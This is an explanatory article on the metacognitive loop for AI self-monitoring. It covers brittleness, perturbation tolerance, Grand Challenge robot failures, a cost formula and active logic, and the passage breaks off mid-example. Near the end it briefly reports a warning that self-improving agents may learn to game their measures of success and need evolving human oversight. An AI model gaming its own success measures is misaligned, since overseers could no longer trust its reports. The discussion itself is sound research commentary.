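# The metacognitive loop and perturbation tolerance in AI systems

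## Brittle systems and the note, assess, guide cycle

The metacognitive loop (MCL) is a design for artificial intelligence systems that monitor their own performance. A system with this loop has predictions about how its actions should turn out. When a prediction fails, the loop notes the failure, assesses what may have gone wrong and guides a response, such as retraining a component, asking a person for help or leaving the problem alone. Don Perlis, Michael Anderson, Tim Oates and colleagues, most of them at universities in Maryland, developed the design in the 2000s to make AI systems less brittle, and tried it in dialogue systems, learning programs, a tank game and robots.

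### Brittleness

Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), Anderson and Perlis called it "arguably the single most important problem in AI". They had in mind a system that does its specified task well but fails completely once conditions move even slightly outside the specification. They pointed out that people adjust easily to most minor changes and many major ones.

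The group's papers repeatedly discuss the 2004 Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles held by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Schmill, Oates and colleagues recount in *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* (2008) that all fifteen entrants had qualified by completing a mile-long obstacle course, but on the longer course each ran into something its team had not prepared it for. Some broke down mechanically, others wandered off course into obstacles their programs could not handle, and several got stuck on an embankment.

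Schmill and colleagues use the term "defensive design" for the usual engineering approach of listing the ways a system might fail and writing a remedy for each. The list becomes unmanageable once a machine works in the real world. They argue that learning is only a limited help, because a learning component also adapts only within the limits its designers set.

*Building Robust Systems* (Sussman, 2007) defines robust systems, the opposite of brittle ones, as those that behave acceptably in a wider range of situations than their designers anticipated. Sussman drew lessons from biology and favoured systems that need only minor modification to fit a new situation. The Maryland group wanted the system itself to detect when it needs modifying and, where possible, to make the change.

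### People and dates

The loop grew out of active logic, in which each inference takes a time step, so that a reasoner can track its own reasoning and notice contradictions. Perlis had been publishing on active logic since at least 1990. Anderson and Perlis, both then at the University of Maryland, College Park, published the founding statement of the metacognitive loop in the *Journal of Logic and Computation* in February 2005. They thanked Oates for discussing the ideas, and Ken Hennacy, Darsana Josyula and Waiyian Chong for helping to design and program the systems. US Air Force and Navy research offices funded some of the work.

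*The metacognitive loop I* (2006), by Anderson, Oates, Chong and Perlis, is mainly about experiments with learning programs, but it also provides the definitions that the rest of the literature relies on. In 2008 Schmill and colleagues described a general-purpose version, a module that diagnoses problems using three linked ontologies, or structured catalogues of concepts. *The Metacognitive Loop* (2010), by Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, restated the architecture and gave the fullest list of responses. By then the collaboration included the University of Maryland's College Park and Baltimore County campuses, Bowie State University, and Franklin & Marshall College, where Anderson had moved.

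### Perturbations, expectations and anomalies

Anderson and colleagues define a perturbation as any change, in the world or in the system itself, that affects the system's performance. Even when the outside world stays the same, a sensor's calibration can drift, parts can wear out, and a store of knowledge can grow unwieldy or lose some of its contents. Performance means any measurable aspect of how the system operates. Anderson and Perlis's examples include task success, validity of inference and average reward over time.

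Perturbation tolerance is the ability to return quickly to the expected level of performance after a perturbation. By this definition, a robot that stops completely but is back to normal in a minute is more tolerant than one that permanently loses a tenth of its speed. The assessment also depends on the performance measure, since a perturbation that slows a robot may not affect its accuracy.

To detect trouble, a system needs expectations to compare its performance with. An expectation is a stated prediction about the outcome of an action or about the system's own performance, and an anomaly is a deviation from an expectation. Anderson and colleagues want a system to have expectations for every action it takes, both for single components and for the system as a whole, as well as more general expectations about what happens when it is working properly.

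A perturbation is a change, and an anomaly is the evidence of that change that the system can detect. If a change hurts performance without violating any of the system's expectations, the system has no anomaly to find. Random noise can also violate an expectation when nothing important has changed, which causes a false alarm. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error and offer a formula for weighing their harm against the benefit of correct detections.

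### How the idea widens elaboration tolerance

Anderson and colleagues present perturbation tolerance as an extension of John McCarthy's idea of elaboration tolerance. In *Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy (2003) calls a formalism elaboration tolerant to the extent that it is easy to modify a set of facts expressed in it to account for new phenomena or changed circumstances.

McCarthy's test case was an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat them. A computer can represent the puzzle with just three digits, which record how many missionaries, cannibals and boats are on the starting bank. The task is then to get from 331 to 000 by legal moves, which is a student exercise.

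Suppose there is one oar on each bank, and the boat needs two oars to carry two people. A human reader can easily take this new fact into account, but the three digits cannot represent oars, so a programmer has to redo the representation. McCarthy called that kind of change "surgery", and wanted logical languages in which a new fact could be added as a sentence, as it can in English. The paper lists many such variations, including one in which a missionary is Jesus Christ and can walk across the water. McCarthy did not claim to have a formalism that could handle them all.

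Anderson and colleagues object that this covers only formal, symbolic systems. An agent may also have sensors, motors and learned habits of action, and it may need to alter those to cope with a changed world, whether or not its axioms change. Elaboration tolerance measures how easily one can change the facts once somebody has supplied the new ones, but a perturbation-tolerant system must also find out from its own results that something needs changing, for example because a wheel has worn down.

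### One turn of the loop

Schmill and colleagues explain the cycle using the example of a person who has always lived in the desert and is suddenly in the middle of a skating rink. The person knows how to walk but has never walked on ice.

The cycle starts from an expectation. The desert dweller expects walking to produce familiar feedback from the muscles and joints, without ever having had to think about it. A computer system needs explicit expectations, such as a prediction that a sensor reading will rise at a certain rate or that an action will reach its goal before a deadline.

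**Note.** The person takes a step and gets feedback that doesn't fit walking. The note stage requires only a mismatch between what should have happened and what did, so the person doesn't yet need to know how ice works.

The **assess** stage considers how serious the anomaly is, whether it needs attention at once, and what its likely cause is. A slippery floor and a weak ankle could both make someone lurch, but they call for different remedies. In the software version, Schmill and colleagues describe the output of this stage as a profile of the anomaly, which the next stage uses to choose a response.

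**Guide.** The person walks more cautiously and deliberately and tries to learn how to walk on ice. In a computer system, the loop usually recommends a response and the host system carries it out. The host system is the one that does the task and that the loop monitors.

The loop then monitors the result. If the response works and no further expectations fail, the software treats the anomaly as resolved and can make the change permanent. If expectations keep failing, it lowers its estimate that this response will help and tries the next candidate, until something works or it decides to ask for help or do something else. Someone on the rink might try shorter steps, then edge towards the barrier, then ask a skater for help.

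Deciding that a response has failed is harder than it sounds. Taking shorter steps to avoid slipping may need a few minutes of practice before it helps, and another slip may just be bad luck. Schmill and colleagues faced the same problem in software, where a repair may take time, depend on feedback from the host, or work only some of the time. They were still working on the problem in 2008.

Haidarian and colleagues add that a system must have expectations before it can note an anomaly, and that it must learn or modify them as it goes, because the world is too complicated for anyone to write a full and accurate set in advance. After an afternoon on the ice, for example, the desert dweller should expect to slide, so a slide is no longer an anomaly.

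### Ground, object and meta levels

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one thinking process by another. The word comes from 1970s psychology, and psychologists still study both functions. Ball and Richardson (2025), in *Metareasoning*, describe their field as the study of the metacognitive processes that monitor and control ongoing thinking and reasoning.

For AI, Schmill and colleagues borrow a layout with three levels from Cox and Raja, in *Metareasoning*, a 2007 manifesto that proposed a common framework for research on the subject:

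- The **ground level** senses the environment and acts on it. On the rink, this is the feet, the muscles and the feeling of the ice.
- The **object level** interprets what the ground level senses and organises its actions. Here it is whatever selects and directs the person's gait.
- The **meta level** monitors the object level and adjusts it. It registers that the usual gait is not working and calls for a different one.

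The metacognitive loop sits at the meta level, and the other two levels belong to the host, but the separation is less strict than this layout suggests. In Schmill and colleagues' design, the loop checks the host's actions and sensor readings against expectations, so much of what it monitors is the outcome of the host's thinking rather than its steps. A purist could call this ordinary error detection at a higher level. The loop's control over the host better justifies the word "metacognition", since the loop can change how the host reasons or learns, as well as what it does next.

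### The psychology behind the design

The design began partly as a guess about the human mind. Anderson and colleagues observe that it can be jarring when something goes wrong, as if one had to shift gears. This suggested to them that noticing and recovering from trouble involves specialised parts of the mind that people may not use for everyday decisions.

Anderson and colleagues cite some evidence for this. Thomas Nelson, John Dunlosky and colleagues reported in 1994 that people studying for a test judge how difficult different parts of the material are and plan their study around those judgments. The accuracy of such judgments correlates with academic performance. Anderson and colleagues also point to a link between metacognition and the frontal lobe. Patients with damage there have trouble with a "reversal shift", in which someone who has learned that a word applies to big things must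 recognise that other people have started using it for small things, and adjust.

These studies are fairly weak support for a computer architecture, and Anderson and Perlis put them in a footnote. A correlation between accurate judgments and good marks could come from general ability, and damage to the frontal lobe impairs more than metacognition. The studies make it plausible that people monitor their own thinking and benefit from it, but they do not test whether the monitoring runs in three stages or whether a machine would benefit in the same way.

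Schmill and colleagues also cite a contrary finding by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, who reported in 1991 that introspection can make people's preferences and decisions worse. Schmill and colleagues suggest that this may hold only when the object level is already working adequately, and that a failed expectation is a sign that it is not. If they are right, the loop should intervene in the host only after it detects an anomaly.

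### A short list of general responses

What does a system do about a problem nobody foresaw? Anderson and colleagues bet that a limited number of strategies will be enough for the vast majority of problems, which would let the loop stay fast and light. Haidarian and colleagues name nine as examples:

- try the action again
- ignore the anomaly
- ask for help
- start training, so as to relearn an old skill or pick up a new one
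- make small random changes, as a stuck robot might do to work itself free
- confirm the data
- check the equipment
- give up on the task
- shut down

These are attractive because none of them requires knowledge of ice, rivers or desert racing. But almost any of them could apply to almost any anomaly, so the system has to choose well. Anderson and Perlis propose that the system compare each anomaly with a stored list of types, each with its own list of possible repairs. It chooses a repair based partly on how much time it has, and both lists can change as it learns. When no type matches, the system can ask for help, use trial and error, put the problem on hold, give up or ignore it.

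Several of these responses do not restore performance. Under the 2006 definition, a robot that stops and calls its operator has not recovered from a perturbation, at least not until the operator fixes it. But Anderson and colleagues argue that a system that noticed a problem it could not solve, moved into a safe state and called for help would in many cases have been a significant improvement on the systems of the day. Robustness in these papers may therefore mean that a system gets back to normal, or only that it fails without doing much damage.

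## The argument that self-monitoring makes systems robust

Anderson and colleagues made the general case for the metacognitive loop in 2006 by comparing it with three other ways of handling unexpected change. Designers can ignore the problem, build in every fix in advance, or have the system continually monitor and model much of the world. Anderson and colleagues claimed that a system does better and uses fewer resources if it monitors its own performance for anomalies and responds to them.

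### The case against the three rivals

They thought it obvious that ignoring problems is a poor policy, and offered no argument for it. But their experiments with learning programs showed that doing little or nothing is often the best response to a very small perturbation, because a drastic repair can do more harm than the perturbation itself. So the loop has to detect small problems and leave them alone. They admit that making this decision wastes time and resources if the system would have ignored those problems anyway.

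They reject building in every fix mainly because, they say, it has failed repeatedly and often spectacularly. Perlis (2010), in *BICA and Beyond*, gives a reason for the failures, using an example from non-monotonic logic, in which a reasoner draws default conclusions and withdraws them when it meets an exception. Birds normally fly, but penguins are an exception, and a penguin fitted with a propeller is an exception to that exception. A designer can go on nesting exceptions, but only after somebody has thought of them. Perlis grants that such a formal account is very useful once the exceptions are known, but it doesn't help with an exception that nobody has met yet.

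Anderson and colleagues argue against modelling the world because it is vast, endlessly detailed and always changing, so nobody can model all of it or know in advance which parts will matter. The system is small by comparison, and its designers know which measures of performance they care about. If a change in the world hurts performance, a system that monitors its performance will detect it. If a change doesn't affect performance, they see no reason to use resources to note it.

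They accept that a system still has to look at the world to check the outcomes of its actions, and that it may need to gather evidence to settle a contradiction between two beliefs. But they argue that the system's current needs can direct this search and keep it manageable.

Anderson and colleagues argue that self-monitoring is useful even for a program that never stops learning. Such a program will eventually adapt to a change by itself, but it must keep exploring, which means regularly taking actions it doesn't currently rate best. A monitored system can follow its best policy until something goes wrong. They also argue against planning for possible changes in advance, because a policy that allows for future conditions performs worse in present ones, and somebody has to know beforehand what might change.

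Experimenting is also too risky for some systems. Anderson and colleagues mention that NASA discourages random innovation, and that a pattern recogniser that keeps learning can drift after a long run of marginal cases. If a system's behaviour is fixed, a perturbation will keep impairing it until someone or something intervenes, so monitoring is more useful there than in a system that adapts without it.

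### The robot at the fence

Anderson and colleagues' first example is a robot in the DARPA Grand Challenge that ran into a fence its sensors couldn't detect. It kept trying to drive forward until someone shut it down to save its motors. Haidarian and colleagues retell the story with a chain-link fence and a robot that spun its wheels in place. They argue that an expectation of forward progress would have exposed the problem.

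Neither paper names the robot. The closest match is Bob, a converted Chevrolet Tahoe that students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) entered in the 2004 race. Caltech's *Watson Lecture* (2004), a university announcement, says Bob veered off course after about 1.3 miles and got caught by a barbed-wire fence. Stewart, who joined the Caltech team for the following year's race, confirms in *The Grand Challenge* that Bob's sensors could not detect the fence.

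Other accounts describe Bob's failure differently. Nagle (2004), in *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem*, quotes DARPA's results, which say that Bob went through the fence, tried to return to the road and couldn't get through the fence again. Officials then disabled it by remote command. Scientific American's *Robots Come Up Short in the Grand Challenge* also says Bob hit a fence and became "confused by the accident". None of these accounts mentions spinning wheels or overheating motors at the fence. Those details fit a different vehicle, Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, which got stuck on a gravel bank and spun its wheels until the rubber caught fire. The papers may have merged the two incidents.

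The main point of the argument still holds, because a map built from Bob's sensors would have contained no fence, however detailed it was, while a simple check on progress could have revealed that something was wrong. But if DARPA's account is right, Bob was already trying to recover rather than just pushing forward, and the recovery failed, so noticing the problem would not have been enough. The same was true of another vehicle in the race, which left the route and spent 90 minutes trying to find it again without moving.

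Caltech's next vehicle, Alice, built for the 2005 race, is a better test of the idea than the original anecdote. Stewart developed its supervisory control module, SuperCon, to detect situations in which every component was working to specification but the vehicle as a whole couldn't achieve its goals. SuperCon mainly dealt with anything that stopped Alice driving forward along the course, and it could take control and reverse. Murray, Burdick and colleagues (2005), in *DARPA Technical Paper*, listed pushing against an invisible barbed-wire fence as an example of a more general failure, the "unseen blocking obstacle".

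This looks a lot like a metacognitive loop, with an expectation of progress, a diagnosis and a response. But engineers added it after their previous robot had hit a fence. The later robot therefore supports the case for self-monitoring, but it doesn't show that self-monitoring replaces the need to anticipate problems during design.

### The satellite that turned away

The other example is harder to check. Controllers told a satellite to turn away from Earth and examine a distant star, but left out the command to turn back. The manoeuvre also turned the satellite's communications dish away from Earth. Anderson and colleagues report that mission control waited months for the satellite to reach a point in its orbit where it could receive commands, and lost it. Haidarian and colleagues say it belonged to NASA, but neither paper gives its name or a date, so it's best to treat the story as an anecdote.

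A similar accident happened to the Voyager 2 probe when planned commands inadvertently pointed its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth, so that it could neither receive commands nor send back data (NASA, 2023). Engineers recovered it two weeks later by "shouting" a command across more than 12 billion miles from a dish in Australia. If that had failed, they would have had to wait until October, when the spacecraft would reset its orientation automatically, according to an earlier update (NASA, 2023).

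The October reset is a design-time fix for the failure that Anderson and colleagues describe. The engineers who built it in only had to foresee that the antenna might one day point the wrong way, not the particular mistake of July 2023. Designers would need the same foresight to add Anderson and colleagues' remedy, an expectation of frequent contact with Earth. A designer who thought to add that expectation could also write a rule that turns the craft towards Earth after a month of silence.

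An expectation of regular contact can catch faults with different causes. Voyager 1, the sister craft, once lost contact because an optical sensor had locked on to the star Alpha Centauri instead of Canopus, according to *radio contact with voyager 1 re established*, a notice from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A confused star sensor has little in common with a faulty command, but both lead to silence, so the same expectation would catch both. A designer who lists causes has to think of each one separately. Monitoring performance therefore has an advantage in detecting trouble, though the two faults might still need different repairs.

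### Is the system easier to model than the world?

The argument against world-modelling assumes that the system is small and easy to model accurately. Alice is a useful test of this assumption because its designers knew it well and had built a module to monitor it.

Alice left the 2005 course after about nine miles. Stewart attributes this to the failure of a laser range-finder, which Alice tried but failed to fix, and an error in the software that estimated its position. Very inaccurate satellite-navigation signals made the error worse, and the software still placed Alice on the course when it was driving outside it.

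In *Distributed Mission and Contingency Management for the DARPA Urban Challenge*, Wongpiromsarn and Murray put more of the blame on the monitor, SuperCon. They write that the failure happened mainly because SuperCon couldn't reason about certain combinations of faults and respond properly, which they attribute to the difficulty of verifying such a complex module. The two accounts are compatible, since SuperCon's job was to cope with faults like the ones Stewart describes. Murray was one of the team's faculty advisers, so the criticism comes from within the team.

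The case suggests that the premise combines two tasks of very different difficulty. A few performance measures, such as speed along the course or time since last contact, are easier to monitor than a desert, but it is not obviously easy to model how dozens of components can fail together. The note stage can work with these few measures, but the assess stage needs at least some of the larger model to find a cause.

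Alice's wrong position estimate also shows how a system's self-monitoring can miss an error. Suppose a monitor checks whether the vehicle is on the course by using the vehicle's own estimate of its position. If the estimate wrongly places the vehicle on the course, the check passes. To detect the error, the monitor needs an independent source of information about the world.

For the 2007 race, Caltech kept self-monitoring but split it among several components. Each module in the planning software handled the faults in its own area and, if it ran out of strategies, passed the failure and the reason for it up the hierarchy. Wongpiromsarn and Murray argue that this let engineers test and verify each module much more fully. A separate health monitor tracked the sensors, actuators and software and estimated what the vehicle could still do, such as turn left at a junction. This design is closer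 to established engineering fault detection than to the single general-purpose module that the Maryland group wanted.

### Do a few strategies go far enough?

The loop's other premise is that a short list of general responses will be enough. Schmill and colleagues reason that a domain may contain a great many possible perturbations, but these cause failure in a limited number of distinct ways, and there are usually even fewer ways of coping. They call this their primary scientific hypothesis and say that their research is meant to test whether, and to what degree, it is correct.

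Perlis defends the premise by analogy with people. Anyone carried off to Finland at night would be astonished and worried, but would find a way to survive, make their concerns known and eventually get home or settle in. By the same reasoning, a machine's way of handling anomalies could be equally independent of subject matter. One objection is that the traveller already knows a lot, including that Finland has police, telephones and people who will probably help, and that pointing and miming work in most places. "Ask for help" is a general strategy, but carrying it out takes plenty of particular knowledge.

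It's also easy to confuse a strategy that applies to a problem with one that solves it. In the 2004 race, a pickup truck stopped with a football-sized rock under its front wheel. One of its builders told Scientific American that the truck didn't know to hit the gas hard. Making small random changes, one of the loop's general strategies, might well have freed it. The satellite could not ask for help, because the fault had cut it off from the people who would have helped. When Alice's range-finder failed, Alice tried to fix it but couldn't. At least one of the loop's general strategies applies in each case, but it's a plausible cure in only one or two.

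The premise is nearly true by definition if handling a problem can include giving up or shutting down. Requiring the system to restore performance makes the claim much stronger, and supporting it would require counting how often each strategy works.

### When the loop pays for itself

Anderson and colleagues expect the benefit of self-monitoring to grow with the size of the perturbation, because a bigger change leaves more performance to recover. They also describe "barrier perturbations", such as a missing fact or an unknown word in a user's request, which block progress on a task however small they are, so the system can't ignore them.

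Against these benefits they set the cost of false alarms, and combine the two in a formula for the overall value of a system with the loop, over a given stretch of time:

(P − F·I + D·V) · (Q/R)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **P** is the total performance the system would have achieved without the loop.
- **F** is the number of false alarms, and **I** is the average cost of each.
- **D** is the number of true detections, and **V** is the average value of each.
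- **R** is the amount of resources used, such as time, memory or processor cycles.
- **Q** is the value of a unit of performance relative to a unit of resource.

I and V are both areas between two curves of performance over time. For a false alarm, the upper curve shows how the system would have performed if the loop had not intervened, and the lower curve shows how it performed while recovering from the unnecessary repair. For a true detection, the upper curve shows the system's performance with the repair, and the lower curve shows its performance without the repair.

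Setting resources aside, the loop helps when performance with it is higher than performance without it:

P − F·I + D·V > P

Subtracting P from both sides and moving the false alarms across gives the condition

D·V > F·I

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a loop makes two true detections that each gain 100 units and raises five false alarms that each lose 50. The detections gain 200 units and the false alarms lose 250, so the system would have been 50 units better off without the loop. With four false alarms, the gains and losses would be equal. For the loop to help, the share of alarms that are genuine must exceed I/(I + V), where I is the loss from a false alarm and V is the gain from a true detection. Here that threshold is one third, and only two of the seven alarms are genuine.

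The 2004 race may include a real case of harmful false alarms. According to the DARPA results that Nagle quotes, a vehicle called TerraMax several times sensed bushes near the road and backed up, and it travelled only 1.2 miles. If the bushes were harmless, each retreat wasted time, although the vehicle was monitoring its surroundings rather than itself.

The formula shows that a sensitive detector isn't automatically a good one, and that a gentler response, which lowers I, can make an oversensitive detector worth having. The formula is harder to use for prediction because both I and V depend on a curve that never happened. An experimenter can estimate that curve by running a simulation twice, but an operator in the field cannot. Using averages also requires the designer to know roughly which perturbations will occur and how often, whereas the loop is meant for perturbations nobody anticipated.

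### The price of resources

The formula also needs care when it includes resources again. To illustrate the role of Q, Anderson and colleagues compare a plain system that delivers 1 unit of performance for 1 unit of resource with a system with the loop that delivers 2 units of performance for 10 of resource. The plain system is better by 5:1 in performance per unit of resource. They then suppose a unit of performance is worth $1.00 and a unit of resource costs $0.10, and conclude that the relative value of the two systems is 1:2 rather than 5:1.

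That doesn't follow from their formula. Q is 10 in this example, and it multiplies both systems' scores. The plain system scores 10 × 1/1 = 10 and the one with the loop scores 10 × 2/10 = 2, so the ratio is still 5:1. The 1:2 ratio compares only the two systems' performance and leaves out the resources they use.

Subtracting costs from benefits gives a more sensible comparison. The plain system earns $1.00 and spends $0.10, for a net $0.90. The system with the loop earns $2.00 and spends $1.00, for a net $1.00. So the system with the loop does better, as Anderson and colleagues wanted to show, but by ten cents rather than a factor of two. If a unit of resource cost 12 cents instead of 10, the system with the loop would do worse, with a net $0.80 against $0.88 for the plain system.

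The slip does not affect the condition D·V > F·I, which does not include resources. It also matters little for the simple loops in the 2006 experiments, which Anderson and colleagues say needed virtually no extra computation, but it matters more for a loop that does elaborate diagnosis on a machine with limited power.

### Does world knowledge come back in?

Critics can say that the loop only moves the difficulty to the knowledge a system needs to form expectations. To expect forward progress, a system must have some idea of what wheels do, and richer expectations need richer knowledge. Haidarian and colleagues concede that their approach may seem to "push the problem into another form". They reply with their short list of general strategies, which people use constantly and programmers can write as algorithms.

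This answers half of the worry, because it addresses the responses but not where the expectations come from. Perlis says more about the expectations. He accepts that they require ideas about how the world works, that a system must be able to learn in order to have such ideas, and that "start training" must therefore be among its available responses. He also allows that one of these requirements might be "AI-hard", meaning as hard as the whole problem of building a flexible intelligence. In that case, the loop could do everything he claims for it and still not produce flexible systems. He bets that none of the requirements is AI-hard and that existing technology will largely suffice.

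The bet looks reasonable for expectations like progress or regular contact, which are easy to state and stay true for years, but less reasonable for a system that has to detect whether it is still on the road.

### Repairs that need repairs

A response is also an action, with its own expectation of success. If that expectation fails, the loop has a new anomaly to handle, and the repair for that may fail too. Perlis calls this an implicit recursion, which raises the question of what makes it stop.

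Schmill and colleagues' loop works down a list of responses, so the process ends if the list is finite and failed repairs don't keep adding to it. Caltech's 2007 software is a practical example. It counted how often Alice had backed up near the same spot and tried a different strategy once the count passed a threshold. When it ran out of strategies at one level, it reported failure to the level above, which could plan a new route.

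Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) respond to a newer version of the objection in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*. They want generative AI to regulate its own output, and they expect critics to object that this regulation is open-ended and resource-intensive. They propose a further layer of control that regulates the regulation, and define a stopping point, m*, as the smallest number of further steps after which the output is good enough for the task within the limits of its context.

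The definition gives a stopping point only if a good enough output eventually arrives. Otherwise, the number it defines doesn't exist, and the definition by itself would let the process run forever. A budget like Caltech's count of reversals is cruder but guarantees that the process ends.

### When thinking makes things worse

Schmill and colleagues answered Wilson and Schooler's 1991 finding about introspection by suggesting that introspection may do harm only where ordinary thinking was already working. But a false alarm is such a case, because the loop interferes with a host that was working adequately. The objection therefore still stands, and its strength depends on how often the loop interrupts a healthy system (F in the formula) and how much harm this does (I).

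Ji and colleagues likewise accept that deliberation doesn't always improve judgement, and cite research on simple rules of thumb that do well with little information. They reply that metacognition need not mean more deliberation. A system that monitors itself can also decide it has thought enough and stop to save resources.

### Changes the loop cannot see

Anderson and colleagues concede that the loop is less effective when a change creates an opportunity without affecting current performance. Suppose a delivery robot has learned to avoid a blocked street. When the street reopens, the detour still takes as long as the robot expects, so the robot keeps taking it. Their only defence, in a footnote, is that imperfect knowledge is a problem for everyone.

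That's true, but the problem doesn't affect all systems equally. A system that keeps exploring will sooner or later try the street, and one that monitors the city will detect that it has reopened. This answers their question about why anyone should use resources to note changes that don't affect performance.

This kind of self-monitoring also misses dangers that have not yet done any harm, which seems more serious than missing an opportunity. Stewart describes a robot looking over a cliff edge, where its laser sensors return either nothing or a reading from the ground far below. Filling the gap by interpolation could make the cliff look like a drivable slope, and the robot would pass a check on forward progress until it reached the edge. Alice's designers dealt with this by assigning a low speed to terrain with no data, which is world-modelling and was the right solution.

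### Fixed loops and self-governing AI

Recent authors have applied the argument to agents built around large language models. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, agree that agents need metacognition but object to loops that people have designed and fixed in advance. They call metacognition "extrinsic" when an outside mechanism decides what the agent learns, how it learns and how to measure its progress, and "intrinsic" when the agent makes these decisions itself.

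They expect extrinsic loops to fail in two situations. A loop that works in one domain may not suit another. A method that improves reasoning by training on correct answers, for instance, is little use for fine motor skills. An agent may also outgrow its loop, for example when its ability to produce solutions gets ahead of its ability to check them.

This applies the case against design-time fixes to the loop itself. If designers can't foresee every problem, they may not be able to foresee the right way to monitor for problems either. The metacognitive loop falls between Liu and van der Schaar's two categories. People design its three fixed stages and supply its first expectations and responses, but the loop can revise expectations and learn which responses work.

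Liu and van der Schaar's evidence is suggestive rather than strong. They compare three existing systems, including Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Voyager tracks its own skills and chooses what to learn next, and it did better than a version that followed a curriculum written by experts. But its method of learning stayed fixed throughout. They say their hypothesis still needs rigorous, systematic studies.

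Ji and colleagues also use argument rather than experiment to ask what else self-governance requires. In their scheme, a system assesses information about its own activity, uses the assessment to choose an action, and carries the result forward into later behaviour. This resembles the note, assess and guide steps of the metacognitive loop, with learning added. They count monitoring as metacognition only if the result is available to guide what the system does next, which rules out a confidence score that nothing acts on.

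They also require that the signals work in the setting where people use them, which the Maryland papers barely discuss. "Ask for help" does nothing if the warning is unreadable, if nobody has the job of answering it, or if users have learned to click past it. Their example is a lending system that has refused someone a loan and is about to advise them to raise their income. The system should first assess whether the advice is feasible and well grounded, and then present, qualify or withhold it. People must also be able to challenge the result.

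Caltech's SuperCon was a fixed module written by people who could read every rule in it, and it was still too complex to verify. The monitor in Liu and van der Schaar's remedy, which an agent rewrites as it goes along, would be harder to check. Liu and van der Schaar warn that agents which develop their own abilities may also develop unsafe behaviour or learn to game their measures of success. They call for human oversight that evolves along with the agent, but do not say how to divide the monitoring between humans and the agent.

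## A logic that notices its own contradictions

Years before the Maryland group attached a metacognitive loop to a robot, Perlis and Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin worked on a smaller version of the same problem. Their host was a program that reasons with stated beliefs, and the anomaly was a contradiction, where the program believes both a sentence and its denial. Their solution was active logic, which lets the program record the contradiction and keep reasoning.

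### Why one contradiction ruins a classical reasoner

In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. If a delivery robot using classical logic believes that a street is both open and not open, it can derive any conclusion.

1. The street is open.
2. So either the street is open or the moon is made of cheese, since an "or" sentence needs only one true half.
3. But the street isn't open, so the moon is made of cheese.

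The argument doesn't depend on the moon, so the robot can prove every sentence in its language the same way. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990) call this the swamping problem in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*. Logicians call a logic with this property "explosive".

Checking each new belief for consistency before accepting it would guard against contradictions, but it can take a very long time. A sentence P is consistent with a set of beliefs only if not-P doesn't follow from them. If the beliefs combine n simple sentences using words like "not" and "if", a truth table can determine this, but it has 2ⁿ rows, which is about a billion for thirty simple sentences and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. For richer languages with "all" and "some", no procedure works in every case, which is why Goldberg and Perlis, in *Real-Time Metacognition and Applications*, reject consistency tests as impractical for a real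 agent.

Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues (2008), in *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*, conclude that allowing contradictions and dealing with them when they surface is the more promising approach. Before accepting P, their reasoner only checks whether not-P is in its current list of beliefs. This is quick, but it misses any conflict the reasoner hasn't yet derived.

### Reasoning one step at a time

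Active logic began as "step logic", which Elgot-Drapkin developed in 1988, according to the University of Maryland's *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind*. In a forerunner, *Step-Logics*, Drapkin and Perlis had proposed studying the steps of reasoning at a given time instead of all the conclusions a reasoner ever reaches. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis compare the traditional approach to a "final tray" that theorems drop into, with no record of when or how they got there.

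Active logic's basic rule, modus ponens, takes one time step:

- Step i: P, P → Q
- Step i + 1: Q

A reasoner that starts at step 1 with P, P → Q and Q → R gets Q at step 2 and R at step 3. *Clashes in the Infosphere, General Intelligence, and Metacognition* (Perlis and Cox, 2012) contrasts this with the programming language Prolog, which would conclude R immediately.

The rule for contradictions has the same form:

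- Step i: P, ¬P
- Step i + 1: Contra(i, P, ¬P)

The Contra sentence is a belief about the reasoner's history. The reasoner keeps this belief whatever it later decides about P, because it remains true that a conflict existed at step i.

Other beliefs need a rule to carry them forward. The inheritance rule copies a belief to the next step unless it belongs to a recorded contradiction or gives the current time.

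The reasoner can also work out what it doesn't know. Its list of beliefs is finite, so it can search the list for a sentence and, if the sentence is missing, record at the next step that it didn't know that sentence at the previous step. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis limit this to sentences that already appear as part of its beliefs, since otherwise it would have infinitely many unknown sentences to record.

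### A contradiction about a brother

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis demonstrated the rules on a puzzle from Robert Moore, in which a man reasons that he has no brother because he would know if he had one. In the hardest of their three computer runs, the man also has information that implies he has a brother, but he hasn't drawn that conclusion yet.

Let B stand for "I have a brother" and P for a fact that implies it, such as "my parents have two sons". The default rule is "if I didn't know B a moment ago, then not-B".

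| Step | New beliefs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P; P → B; the default rule | Given |
| 2 | B; "I didn't know B at step 1" | Modus ponens; looking through the list |
| 3 | ¬B | The default rule |
| 4 | Contra(3, B, ¬B) | The contradiction rule |
| 5 | B | Modus ponens again, from P and P → B |

After step 4 the reasoner inherits neither B nor ¬B. B returns at once because the beliefs that support it are still there. ¬B doesn't return, because the default rule that supported it depends on what the reasoner knew a moment earlier, and by then he knew B.

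This answer is right, but getting it depends on how the programmer words the default rule. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis also tried the wording "if it is now step x, then, if I didn't know B at step x − 1, not-B". Classical logic treats the two versions as equivalent. In active logic, though, the reasoner uses the current time to detach the second half, "if I didn't know B at step 1, then not-B". That condition stays true, so the reasoner keeps deriving not-B long after it learns B. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis called this a "dangling time parameter" and had no general cure for it in 1990.

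### Late for lunch

A reasoner needs a clock that advances as it reasons, even when its beliefs are consistent. Suppose it has a lunch appointment at noon, at a restaurant fifteen minutes' walk away, and a rule to leave at 11:45. At 11:40, it starts comparing two routes.

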